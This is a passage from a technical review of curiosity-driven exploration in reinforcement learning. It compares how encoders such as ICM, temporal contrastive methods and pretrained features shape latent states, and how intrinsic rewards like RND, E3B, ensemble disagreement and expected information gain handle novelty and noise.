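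Designers sometimes deal with this by hand. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) tested exploring agents in MiniHack, a dungeon game in which the agent has to fetch a key to open a door or a chest. The world model reconstructs images, but the agent also receives a binary flag that marks when it picks up a key. The flag removes the hardest part of the representation problem in these tasks.

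### Predicting the action

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) argued in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that the latent state should keep whatever the agent controls, along with things that can affect the agent but that it cannot control, such as another driver's car. The state should ignore anything in neither group, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), trains the encoder $\phi$ on inverse dynamics. A network sees the latent states before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. With a fixed set of actions, the loss is

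$$L_I = -\log p(a_t \mid \phi(o_t), \phi(o_{t+1}))$$

A forward model $f$ then predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and its error is the intrinsic reward:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|f(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. When the agent in the building turns left, the whole view shifts to the right, so the encoder needs to keep the positions of walls and doors. A new picture on the screen reveals nothing about the action, so the encoder has no reason to keep it.

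Pathak and colleagues tested this in a 3D maze by replacing 40% of each image with white noise. The ICM agent still learned to reach the goal, 270 steps from the start, with a perfect score. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise. With the goal 350 steps away and no noise, ICM got a perfect score in 66% of runs, and the pixel version never succeeded.

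But the loss preserves less than Pathak and colleagues wanted. Another driver's car does not help identify which action the agent just took, so the encoder can drop it. The encoder may also drop the key. The key's disappearance from the floor does identify the pick-up action, but the agent rarely picks it up in early data. While the agent carries the key, the camera does not show it, and walking looks the same with or without it.

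An inverse model's training signal can also be weak. In *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Ermolov and Sebe, 2020), an inverse model trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* predicted the action correctly about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing.

### The 2018 comparison

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, kept ICM's kind of reward, the error in predicting the next latent state, and varied the encoder. They proposed that a latent state for curiosity should be

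- compact, meaning that it has few dimensions and leaves out irrelevant detail;
- sufficient, meaning that it contains everything important;
- stable, meaning that it does not change during training, because a changing reward is harder to learn from.

Burda and colleagues compared raw pixels, a variational autoencoder (VAE, a network that reconstructs images from a compressed random code), inverse dynamics features as in ICM, and random features, which come from a network that keeps its random starting weights. They scored the four options as follows.

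| | Pixels | Random features | VAE | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | no | maybe | yes | yes |
| Sufficient | yes | maybe | yes | maybe |
| Stable | yes | yes | no | no |

None of them is certain to meet all three requirements. Pretraining an encoder and then freezing it would make it stable, but Burda and colleagues point out that the training images must first be collected. A randomly acting agent mostly sees the area around its starting point, and an encoder trained on those images won't generalise to the rest of the game.

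The study ran curious agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, the agents received no external reward and no signal that an episode had ended. Dying only returned them to the start of the game, and they learned to avoid it because they could already predict what happens there. The game score served only to measure results.

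Pixels did badly everywhere. The VAE did no better than random or inverse dynamics features and was somewhat unstable, so Burda and colleagues dropped it from the full comparison. An agent with inverse dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent with random features did so in 70%. Inverse dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48. Chance alone would give 24, so the study doesn't show that learning the features helped on Atari.

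Burda and colleagues suggest that random features did well because they give the forward model a fixed target and because Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters. Game score is also an imperfect measure of exploration. It rises with curiosity when the designers have placed points along the way, but in some games the curious agents scored lower than random play.

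Learned features did better in a transfer test. Burda and colleagues trained agents by curiosity alone on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*, then continued training them on other levels. Both kinds of features helped on level 1-2, which looks similar. On level 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, only the inverse dynamics features gave an advantage over starting from scratch. This difference comes from one pair of levels in one game, and Burda and colleagues ask for more tests.

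The comparison is eight years old and covers only one type of reward. Its three requirements are still a good checklist, but there are now more encoders to choose from.

### Predicting future latent states

ICM's encoder learns to identify actions. A more direct approach trains the encoder and forward model together, so that the next latent state becomes predictable:

$$L = \|f(\phi(o_t), a_t) - \phi(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

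With this loss alone, the model can learn the same latent vector for every image, so practical methods add something to prevent that. For example, an RSSM is also trained to reconstruct the image, and BYOL-Explore, an agent from 2022, predicts the outputs of a slowly updated copy of its encoder.

With collapse ruled out, the loss favours details that the forward model can predict, so the learned state tends to leave out random pictures. It may also leave out useful details that the model cannot predict yet. For example, until the model learns that the key opens the door, it can predict the door's opening no better than the random pictures on the screen.

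### Learning from time

Ermolov and Sebe trained their encoder on a different principle, that images seen close together in time should have similar latent states. They took pairs of frames at most two steps apart and minimised the distance between them:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\,\|v_t - v_{t+k}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{cov}(v) = I$$

Here $v$ is a latent vector with 32 coordinates. The condition on the right prevents collapse by requiring every coordinate to have a variance of 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others. The method enforces this by rescaling each batch (whitening).

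Suppose the image in the building had a small icon in the corner whenever the agent held the key, and the agent picks the key up halfway through a 400-step episode. A coordinate that is −1 before the pick-up and +1 afterwards has a variance of 1. Its value differs only in pairs of frames that straddle the pick-up. These are about 0.4% of all pairs, and each adds $2^2 = 4$ to the loss, so the average loss is about 0.015. A coordinate with the same variance that follows the random picture on the screen takes unrelated values in the two frames, so its average loss is 2. The loss is therefore much lower for a coordinate that tracks the key than for one that tracks the screen, and the number of pixels the icon covers hardly matters as long as the network can detect it.

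The method loses anything brief. Representing a lamp that flashes for one frame to show that a door is unlocked would incur a large penalty, even if the flash were the most important event in the episode.

Ermolov and Sebe compared encoders trained on 400,000 images from a random agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* by plotting their latent states along one path through the first room. Inverse dynamics features mixed up points that were far apart on the path. A contrastive method, trained to pick the true next latent state from a set of alternatives, mainly captured repeating animations. Their own method arranged the path into smooth curves, with jumps at important events. The comparison is weak evidence by itself because it relies on a visual impression of one hand-made path.

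The game scores are better evidence. The agent's intrinsic reward was the prediction error of a recurrent world model in the learned latent space. After 50 million frames, it beat five earlier exploration methods on four of six hard Atari games. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it averaged 2,276 points, compared with 387 for the best of the others and 161 for ICM. On *Solaris* it scored lower than all the other methods. When Ermolov and Sebe replaced their encoder with random features and changed nothing else, the score on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell to 0, although they ran this test only once per game.

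Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, look further ahead than two steps. Their method, C-TeC, learns one encoder $\phi(s,a)$ for the present state and action and another, $\psi(s_f)$, for future states. For each present state in a batch, it draws a real future state from the same trajectory, at a random distance, and uses the future states of the other examples as decoys. The contrastive loss rewards the encoders for placing the real future closer than the decoys:

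$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{C((s,a),\,s_f)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{C((s,a),\,s_f^{(j)})/\tau}}\right], \qquad C = -\|\phi(s,a) - \psi(s_f)\|$$

where $\tau$ is a learned scale and the sum includes the real future. The intrinsic reward is the distance $\|\phi(s,a) - \psi(s_f)\|$, so the agent earns more where the future is hard to identify from the present. In the ideal case, the expected reward is

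$$-D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(s_f \mid s,a)\ \|\ p(s_f)\,\big]$$

with both distributions taken from the agent's past experience.

Suppose the future states in the buffer divide equally among four places. The expected reward is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39, from a dead end where every future lies in the same place, and 0 from a hall whose futures spread evenly over all four. The agent therefore prefers the hall. It seeks places that lead to many futures it has already seen, and new places are added to the buffer as the agent reaches them.

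This encoder keeps information that helps match a present observation to a future one. A random picture doesn't help, and in a test with a noisy television, the agent did as well with the noise as without it. The animations that attracted the contrastive method in Ermolov and Sebe's comparison are probably less of a problem here, because an animation's phase helps identify the next frame but is little help in identifying a frame an unknown number of steps away.

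C-TeC reached more distinct positions than ICM and two other methods in two mazes, and moved a cube to more positions in a robot-arm task. One of the other methods, APT, also uses a contrastive loss, but it learns to match altered copies of the same observation rather than the present with the future. APT also uses a different reward, so the encoder may not explain all of C-TeC's advantage over it. C-TeC did far better than ETD, another method based on temporal distance, in the survival game *Crafter*, but worse on the robot arm. Mohamed and colleagues leave images and partial observability to future work, which is a serious limitation for an agent with a camera.

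They also note that the reward goes up where the encoders fail to capture something needed for the matching, so a discarded difference can still affect the reward. If the latent state in front of the locked door is the same with and without the key, "open" sometimes works from that state and sometimes doesn't. The agent's predictions there stay poor, which may attract it to the door, but it cannot learn what makes the door open.

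### Predicting reward and value

MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2020, does without reconstruction. It encodes an observation, runs its model forward for $K$ steps with the actions that the agent really took, and trains all its networks together on

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell_r(r_{t+k}, \hat{r}_k) + \ell_v(G_{t+k}, \hat{v}_k) + \ell_p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat{p}_k)$$

The three terms compare predicted rewards with observed rewards, predicted values with estimated returns, and predicted action probabilities with those that a search produced. The latent state does not have to resemble the observation. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent because it only has to give the right values.

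This is similar to $\phi_{Q^*}$. It can ignore the screen, and it compresses more than a model of everything the camera sees. It is a good choice for board games because every game ends with a result. In the building, however, an encoder that outputs a constant predicts every reward perfectly until the agent first enters the fourth room, and it gives the search no basis for preferring one action over another. If we computed ensemble disagreement in this latent space, it would soon vanish because all the models would learn to predict the same constant.

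A value-equivalent model therefore needs another training signal until the agent finds reward. The model could, for example, predict an additional reward that responds to the right events early on, which is one effect of the method in *SENSEI*.

### Features learned from other data

An encoder trained on images the agent did not collect can recognise a key before the agent has seen one. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) used such encoders in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* to avoid the mutual dependence between representation and exploration, which they call a chicken-and-egg problem.

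The encoders had learned to match photographs with their captions. People mention the important objects in a caption and leave out the exact angle and lighting, so two views of the same toy should get similar latent states. The encoders stayed frozen and were used only to compute the intrinsic reward, while the policy learned its own features from scratch.

In a simulated city with no external reward, the agent earned intrinsic reward for reaching latent states unlike those earlier in the episode. It covered about twice as much ground with the pretrained encoder as with inverse dynamics features. In a simulated house, its sample efficiency improved by 50–70% on lifting objects or putting them in a given place, and by 18–38% on finding a named toy, depending on the pretrained model.

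Pretrained features might help only because they sort images into fewer groups. To test this, Tam and colleagues trained a captioning network during exploration and used its errors as the intrinsic reward. In a control version, they kept the caption frequencies the same but assigned each caption to images that produced similar outputs from a random network, regardless of content. The control agent learned the lifting task faster than a baseline that worked on raw images, but it failed at placing and finding objects. So both the number of groups and how the captions group images matter.

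The pretraining data also matters. Features pretrained on ImageNet, a data set for naming the single main object in a photograph, helped with lifting and placing but made exploration worse in the search task, where scenes contain many objects. Tam and colleagues expect pretrained features to help less in environments that look unlike the training photographs, such as Atari games.

Sancaktar and colleagues instead use a pretrained model to reward the agent for reaching interesting states. The agent first explores by ensemble disagreement, for 500,000 steps in MiniHack. GPT-4 then picks the more interesting image from pairs collected in this phase, and a small network learns a reward from these choices. In the main exploration phase, the agent receives both this reward and one for ensemble disagreement. Disagreement gets more weight in interesting states, so that the agent tries new actions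 there.

The latent state still comes from an RSSM trained on the agent's own data, but the RSSM is also trained to predict the new reward, which peaks at moments such as picking up the key. This probably leads the encoder to represent the key long before the agent finds any external reward. Sancaktar and colleagues report that their agent interacts with more objects and that its world model speeds up later learning, but they do not isolate the effect on the latent state. Their method also doesn't fully solve the chicken-and-egg problem, because GPT-4 can only judge images that the first round of exploration has produced.

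### Remembering what the camera no longer shows

None of these losses can recover the key from an image that doesn't show it. The agent needs a latent state that summarises its history instead of a single frame, both to choose actions and to judge what is new.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, studied the first of these needs. They combined six policy networks with two intrinsic rewards that reset every episode. Five of the networks have different kinds of memory, and one has none. One of the rewards, E3B, favours observations unlike those earlier in the episode.

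In one task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start but leaves the path unchanged, so the agent has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. Without intrinsic reward, the five networks with memory succeeded in 14–20% of episodes. With the intrinsic reward E3B, exploration revealed the path to all the agents, but only some could remember it. The two best networks then succeeded in 56% and 63% of episodes, but an LSTM, a recurrent network, only improved from 14% to 17%, and the network without memory fell from 6% to almost zero.

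In another task, the agent had to look at an object near the start and remember it at a distant junction, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Three of the networks with memory stayed at chance without intrinsic reward and reached 91–98% with E3B. One object is easy to remember, so these networks had only needed better exploration. The network without memory never beat chance. In a third task, the agent had to repeat a dictated sequence, and intrinsic reward made almost no difference because there was nothing to explore.

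Malegaonkar and colleagues also changed what the external reward was for. E3B became redundant or harmful when the agent was rewarded for each step forward along the invisible path, but was as useful as before when the agent was rewarded about as often for something irrelevant. A designer should therefore consider whether the reward helps the agent learn what to remember, as well as how often the agent receives it.

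The study shows that a policy needs memory to benefit from exploration. It doesn't test whether the intrinsic reward itself should depend on history, because the encoder behind that reward received only the current observation in all these experiments.

Ermolov and Sebe did test that in a small labyrinth. The agent sees only which of the four walls of its current room have doors, so many rooms look identical. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the agent has visited every room or taken 1,000 steps. The labyrinth changes every episode. In a labyrinth of nine rooms, an agent without intrinsic reward averaged −12.4, and one rewarded for the errors of a recurrent world model averaged −10.8. When the world model had no memory, the result was −969. MBIE-EB, which counts identical-looking rooms as the same state, got −55.7.

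An intrinsic reward without memory was therefore much worse than none. With 16 rooms, the agent without intrinsic reward failed completely, scoring −1,000, while the agent with the recurrent world model averaged −23.5. The same pattern appeared on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where removing the world model's memory cut the score to 397, again in a single run.

An RSSM can use $h_t$ to remember that the agent has picked up the key, but training only encourages this if it improves a later prediction. In the building, that happens when the agent tries the door. If the replay buffer contains no sequence in which the agent picks up the key and then opens the door, forgetting the key does not increase the model's training loss.

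### How exploration improves the encoder

*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much exploration improves the encoder in experiments with simulated robot arms. Its system, DySCOVER, trains an autoencoder on camera images and a recurrent world model on the resulting latent states. The world model's loss does not train the autoencoder, so the world model's errors can improve the autoencoder only by changing which images the robot collects.

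The baseline policy earned intrinsic reward for images that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. DySCOVER added a reward for transitions that the world model predicted worse than expected. Zarifis and colleagues tested each autoencoder on the same 3,000 images of the robot in random positions. After 10 million steps, the reconstruction error was 14.5% lower with DySCOVER than with the baseline. DySCOVER matched the baseline's final result after about 4 million steps. Random actions gave an error 26% higher than the baseline's.

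The smaller differences are less certain. Rewarding the world model's errors alone reduced the reconstruction error by 3.7%, but DySCOVER's results varied by about 4% across three random seeds.

Zarifis and colleagues then added objects to the scene and continued training. DySCOVER's policy pushed objects more often than the baseline's, and the largest displacement per training cycle was 47% greater on average. Reconstruction error on a separate set of images was 5.6% lower overall, 17% lower on the objects, and 24% lower on the robot. The overall reduction was smaller because background fills so much of each image.

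An agent that turns to external reward too early loses some of this benefit. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) reports that a simulated agent searching for water learned transitions less well the more often it switched to seeking reward. It reached the water fastest when the probability of switching was about 0.025 to 0.05. Zarifis and colleagues measured only how well the autoencoder reconstructs images, not whether the better encoder would also help a robot plan or handle objects.

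## Choosing the intrinsic reward

The encoder determines which differences an agent can notice, and the intrinsic reward determines which of them it seeks out. Most intrinsic rewards measure either novelty (how little a latent state resembles earlier ones) or ignorance (how much the world model still has to learn about a transition). In most of the building, the two lead to the same behaviour because a room the agent has never entered is both new and poorly modelled. They lead to different behaviour in front of the screen, where every picture is new but the world model has nothing left to learn.

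### Distance to earlier states

Latent states are usually vectors of real numbers and almost never repeat exactly, so counting visits to them is pointless. But the agent can measure how far a new latent state lies from those it has stored. APT (Active Pre-Training), a method from 2021, gives the reward

$$r_{\text{int}} = \log\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z' \in N_k(z)} \|z - z'\|\Big)$$

where $N_k(z)$ contains the $k$ stored states nearest to $z$. If those neighbours are all 0.1 away, the agent earns $\log 1.1$, or about 0.10. If they are all 2 away, it earns $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

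The logarithm comes from an estimate of density. If $k$ of $n$ stored states lie within a distance $R$ of $z$, the density of experience around $z$ is roughly $k/(nVR^d)$, where $d$ is the number of latent coordinates and $VR^d$ is the volume of a ball of radius $R$. The negative logarithm of this density is $d\log R$ plus a constant, so rewarding a larger $\log R$ leads the agent to seek out thinly visited parts of the latent space. The average negative log density over all visits estimates their entropy, which is highest when the agent spreads its visits evenly.

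Two other methods from 2021 use nearly the same reward with different encoders. RE3 measures distances between the outputs of a randomly initialized network that is never trained. Proto-RL (Yarats and colleagues) learns its encoder together with a set of prototypes, which are reference vectors spread over the latent space. It selects stored states that cover all the prototypes, then measures a state's distance to the $k$-th nearest of them.

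All three rewards need a latent space in which distance reflects importance. Suppose picking up the key moves one coordinate by 0.1, while turning a corner moves many coordinates by a total distance of 2. The agent earns far more reward for turning corners, and nothing in the formula corrects this. If the encoder retains information about the random pictures on the screen, their latent states will also tend to be far apart, however many the agent has stored.

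### The elliptical reward

E3B, which dates from 2022, does adjust for scale. Within each episode, it records which directions in latent space the agent has already covered:

$$C_{t-1} = \lambda_C I + \sum_{i<t} \phi(o_i)\,\phi(o_i)^\top, \qquad r_{\text{int}} = \phi(o_t)^\top C_{t-1}^{-1}\, \phi(o_t)$$

Here $\phi$ is an encoder trained on inverse dynamics, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_C$ is a small constant. E3B extends visit counting to vectors, since the reward for a state would be $1/(n + \lambda_C)$ after $n$ visits in the episode if $\phi$ were a one-hot encoding of the state.

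Suppose the latent state has two coordinates, the first for being in the hall and the second for holding the key, and let $\lambda_C = 1$. After 99 steps in the hall without the key, $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Another such step earns the agent 1/100 = 0.01. If the key raises the second coordinate to only 0.5, the agent earns 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, or 26 times as much. The formula amplifies this small change because the second coordinate has not varied before.

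But E3B can give little reward for a new combination of familiar features. If the agent has also spent 99 steps holding the key outside the hall, both diagonal entries are 100. Entering the hall with the key for the first time in the episode then earns only 0.02, even though the count for that combination would be zero. The encoder has to represent the combination separately for E3B to reward it as new.

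### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND), from 2018, uses two networks. One of them, $f$, keeps its random starting weights, while the other, $\hat{f}$, learns to reproduce its output on the observations the agent has collected. The reward is the remaining error:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \|\hat{f}(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

RND's prediction error tends to be small for observations similar to those in the training data and large for others. RND doesn't need a world model, and its target depends only on the observation, so the predictor network can in principle learn it exactly. A random transition therefore causes no lasting error if it leads to one of a few familiar observations. But if a screen can show too many different images for the network to learn, the agent can keep earning reward by watching it.

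RND does not use a learned encoder, but the designer still has to choose what the input contains. If the input is a camera image, the key may hardly affect the output of either network. If the input lists the agent's position, RND works like a soft count of positions.

### Multiplying two kinds of novelty

A reward that fades over the agent's lifetime can leave it with no reason to cross familiar rooms on the way to an unfamiliar one. A reward that resets every episode avoids this, but an agent that relies on it cannot distinguish a room it has entered a thousand times from one it has never seen. Never Give Up, an agent from 2020 and a predecessor of Agent57, multiplies the two:

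$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K(z, z_i)} + c}\ \cdot\ \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\}$$

The sum runs over the nearest latent states from the same episode. The function $K$ is close to 1 for nearly identical states and close to 0 for distant ones, so the sum acts as a soft count. The constant $c$ is small. The multiplier $\alpha$ is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its running average.

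In Never Give Up, the first factor of the reward is about 0.5 if the agent has been in nearly the same state four times in this episode. An RND error two standard deviations above average raises the reward to 1.5, while a familiar observation leaves it at 0.5. Never Give Up computes the first factor from inverse dynamics features, so this factor also depends on whether the encoder represents what the agent can control.

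The lower limit of 1 on the multiplier matters. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) tested a product of E3B and ensemble disagreement without such a limit. Over twelve tasks, the product did worse than disagreement alone, presumably because it can be close to zero when either factor is, even if the other is high.

### Prediction error and surprise

Rewards for ignorance depend on the world model's predictions. The most direct one is the surprise at a transition, $-\log p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. If the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance, this amounts to the squared error:

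$$r_{\text{int}} = \|f(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2$$

This is the ICM reward, apart from a scaling factor. An RSSM offers another measure of surprise, which is how far the new image shifts the model's estimate of the latent state:

$$r_{\text{int}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

Training already computes the divergence between posterior and prior, so using it as an intrinsic reward adds almost no computation. In *DREAMer-VXS*, Chakraborty (2025) trains an RSSM for a ground vehicle with a laser scanner and argues that the world model's learning signal can serve as an intrinsic reward.

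Both rewards need an encoder that leaves out randomness, because neither separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If the screen shows one of two pictures with equal probability and the latent state records which, a perfect prior gives each picture a probability of one half. Once the image is observed, the posterior gives the picture shown a probability of one, so the divergence between the two is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, at every step the agent watches. The representation loss also reduces this divergence, so the reward for a transition can disappear even if the model never learned to predict it.

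### The noisy television

An agent that seeks surprise will choose the most random transitions it can find, because even with a perfect model, the expected surprise equals the entropy of the transition. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

Burda and colleagues tested prediction error as an intrinsic reward in a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the room furthest away. It can step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Without intrinsic reward, it did not find the goal in any run. When rewarded for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time, whether it used inverse dynamics features or random ones.

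They then added a television to the maze and an action that switches it to a random channel. Learning became much slower with both kinds of features, although some agents did reach the goal consistently after enough training. Inverse dynamics features can filter out a screen that changes by itself, but here a new picture shows that the agent has just changed the channel, so encoding the screen helps predict the agent's action.

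Burda and colleagues built this environment because they had not seen the problem in their games, but it does occur in at least one. In *Bank Heist*, banks reappear in random places and the player can drop bombs that explode unpredictably. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) found that these features soon halted the progress of BYOL-Explore, which rewards prediction error.

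Burda and colleagues point out that a deterministic event can also look random if the agent's model is weak or the environment is partially observable. For example, an agent whose latent state omits the key cannot predict whether a locked door will open, so the door has the same effect as a noisy television.

### Five models in front of a screen

Ensemble disagreement replaces the error of one model with the spread among several. For $M$ transition models with mean prediction $\bar{f}$, the reward is

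$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \|f_m(z_t, a_t) - \bar{f}(z_t, a_t)\|^2$$

Suppose the screen shows 0 or 1 at random and one latent coordinate records the digit. The best prediction under squared error is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 whichever digit appears, so the squared error stays at 0.25. Five well-trained models all predict 0.5, so their disagreement is 0.

Now the agent finds a new door. For a coordinate that describes what lies behind it, the five models predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 1.0 and the variance is

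$$\frac{0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04}{5} = 0.02$$

An agent rewarded for disagreement therefore goes to the door. If the true value turns out to be 1, the models' average squared error at the door is also 0.02, so an agent rewarded for error would prefer the screen, where its reward is more than twelve times as large.

The experiments by Joseph and colleagues mostly support this. They added an action-dependent random distraction to three grid worlds in which the agent has to find and use objects. ICM, RND, APT, E3B and the product of E3B with disagreement all dropped to almost no successes. Only the two agents rewarded for ensemble disagreement alone, one with a correction for repetition and one without, continued to solve the tasks. In a maze with a four-legged robot, however, plain disagreement covered less ground with the distraction than without it, so Joseph and colleagues' description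 of these two agents as immune to the distraction "by construction" is too strong. The models' predictions take time to converge to 0.5, and until then they may disagree about the screen as well.

Disagreement can also fail where prediction error does not. If the latent state omits the key and the agent holds it in half of its attempts at the door, the models all learn that "open" works half the time. Their disagreement falls to 0, as it does for the screen, and the agent stops trying the door. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep returning to it. Disagreement therefore filters out randomness well only if the encoder has kept the causes of whatever looks random.

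### Agreement without data

Disagreement can be low because the models have learned to predict a transition accurately, or because their predictions happen to match without any data to support them. In the example above, all five models could predict 1.0 at a door that none of them has any data about, and the reward there would be 0.

This is more likely when the models share parts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines an ensemble for predicting a robot's motion whose members share most of their early processing in a common trunk. The members disagreed too little relative to their actual errors. Independently trained models did 2.03 times better, but they were also trained on the data in different orders, so sharing may not explain the whole difference. Even the independent ensemble was 5.2 times overconfident when predicting 100 steps ahead. Its one-standard-deviation intervals contained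 the true value about 15% of the time, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

The transition models in a world model also usually share an encoder. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies three models on top of one frozen encoder. It warns that its explanation depends on this sharing and that world models with learned encoders may behave differently.

Disagreement that ranks transitions wrongly is a more serious problem than a reward with the wrong scale, which a designer can fix by adjusting $\lambda$. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the disagreement among five models had a correlation of 0.68 with their prediction error in situations typical of a policy trained on the task, but only 0.03 under random behaviour. Disagreement was therefore informative close to the training data but not further away, where an exploring agent most needs it.

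*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why disagreement among models can misstate an agent's uncertainty. In its analysis, training leaves a model's starting weights unchanged in any direction that the data do not constrain. In those directions, the variance among the models depends on the scale $\alpha$ of the random starting weights, while the variance that Bayes' rule would assign depends on the scale $\tau$ of the prior. The ratio of the first variance to the second is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Doubling the scale of the starting weights therefore quadruples the variance among the models without changing what the agent knows.

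A designer can reduce these problems by training the models separately, with different starting weights and data samples. This takes more computation, and Jarrett and colleagues note that large models often converge to the same outputs anyway.

### Expected information gain

Disagreement is an approximation of a quantity with a firmer theoretical basis. Suppose the agent has a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ of the true transition function. The information gain from a transition is the reduction in its uncertainty about $\theta$. The agent can calculate this only after it has seen the outcome, so for choosing actions it needs the expected information gain (EIG), an average over possible outcomes. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that if an ensemble stands in for the distribution over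 $\theta$, this is

$$\text{EIG}(s,a) = H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(s' \mid s,a)\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\big[p_m(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew which model was right, and it covers the randomness in the environment. The difference is a measure of disagreement between whole distributions instead of single predictions.

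In front of the screen, all five models give each digit a probability of 0.5, so both terms are 1 bit and the EIG is 0. Now suppose the agent finds an unfamiliar switch, and the models give probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 that it works. The average is again 0.5, so the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But the entropies of the individual models average 0.74 bits, so the agent can expect to gain 0.26 bits by trying the switch.

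Information gain measures how much an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about the rules by which states change. It is easily confused with the RSSM's divergence between posterior and prior, which also compares beliefs before and after an observation, but those beliefs are about the present latent state. An agent that sees which digit is on the screen learns about the state but nothing about the rules.

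Caron and colleagues prove that information gain falls to zero as data accumulate, if the prior allows for the true dynamics and the data are informative enough to identify them. The agent's values then return to those of the original task, so the intrinsic reward does not permanently distort its behaviour. This guarantee does not extend to prediction error in a random environment.

They also derive how fast the gain can fade when a smooth transition function is modeled with a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. The rate is $n^{-1/(2 + D/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions, $D$ is the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ here measures smoothness. With $\alpha = 2$, reducing the gain tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data in two dimensions and $10^{12}$ times as much in 20. World models used in practice can exploit more structure than smoothness,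 but the comparison shows why a compact representation helps the agent finish exploring.

The proofs assume a proper Bayesian distribution over $\theta$, which a small ensemble of neural networks only approximates. If the networks make the same predictions by chance, the EIG formula gives 0, as does the variance.

Even so, the two rewards differ in noisy places. Under a normal approximation for a single coordinate, a disagreement of variance $v$ on top of random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is worth at most

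$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + v/\sigma^2\big)$$

With $v = 0.02$, this comes to 0.55 if the noise variance is 0.01 and about 0.01 if it is 1. The variance of the predictions is the same in both cases, but one observation provides much less information about which model is right when the noise is large. Computing EIG therefore requires an estimate of the noise as well as of the next state.

### Paying once for the same lesson

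An agent that plans several steps ahead can collect a disagreement reward at every step, even if one observation would resolve the disagreement at all of them. For example, if its models predict different movements for the robot's leg, every step of a planned walk looks informative. Joseph and colleagues developed the Conditional Information Gain (CIG) reward to correct this.

Let $\delta_m^{(t)}$ be the difference between model $m$'s prediction at step $t$ and the ensemble's mean. The method compares steps through

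$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \big(\delta_m^{(j)}\big)^\top \delta_m^{(t)}$$

The diagonal entry $K_{tt}$ is the ordinary disagreement at step $t$. An off-diagonal entry is large when the same models deviate in the same way at both steps. The reward is

$$r_t = \log\Big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}_{<t}^\top \tilde{K}_{<t}^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{<t}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{k}_{<t}$ holds the entries that link step $t$ to earlier steps, $\tilde{K}_{<t}$ is the matrix for those earlier steps with $\sigma^2 d$ added to its diagonal, and $\sigma^2 d$ is the estimated noise summed over the $d$ latent coordinates. The subtracted term removes whatever the earlier steps would already have revealed.

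Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1, and the noise term is 0.1. If the models disagree in unrelated ways at the two steps, each step earns $\log 1.1$, or about 0.10. If they disagree in exactly the same way at both steps, the second earns $\log(1.1 - 1/1.1)$, or about −1.66. Plain disagreement gives each step a reward of 1 in either case.

The comparison uses dot products because the exact calculation fails when there are few models. If five models represent everything that might be true, the agent can learn at most which of the five is right. That is about 2.3 bits of information, and a single observation may provide all of it. When Joseph and colleagues left out their remedy in the robot maze, exploration stalled early in training.

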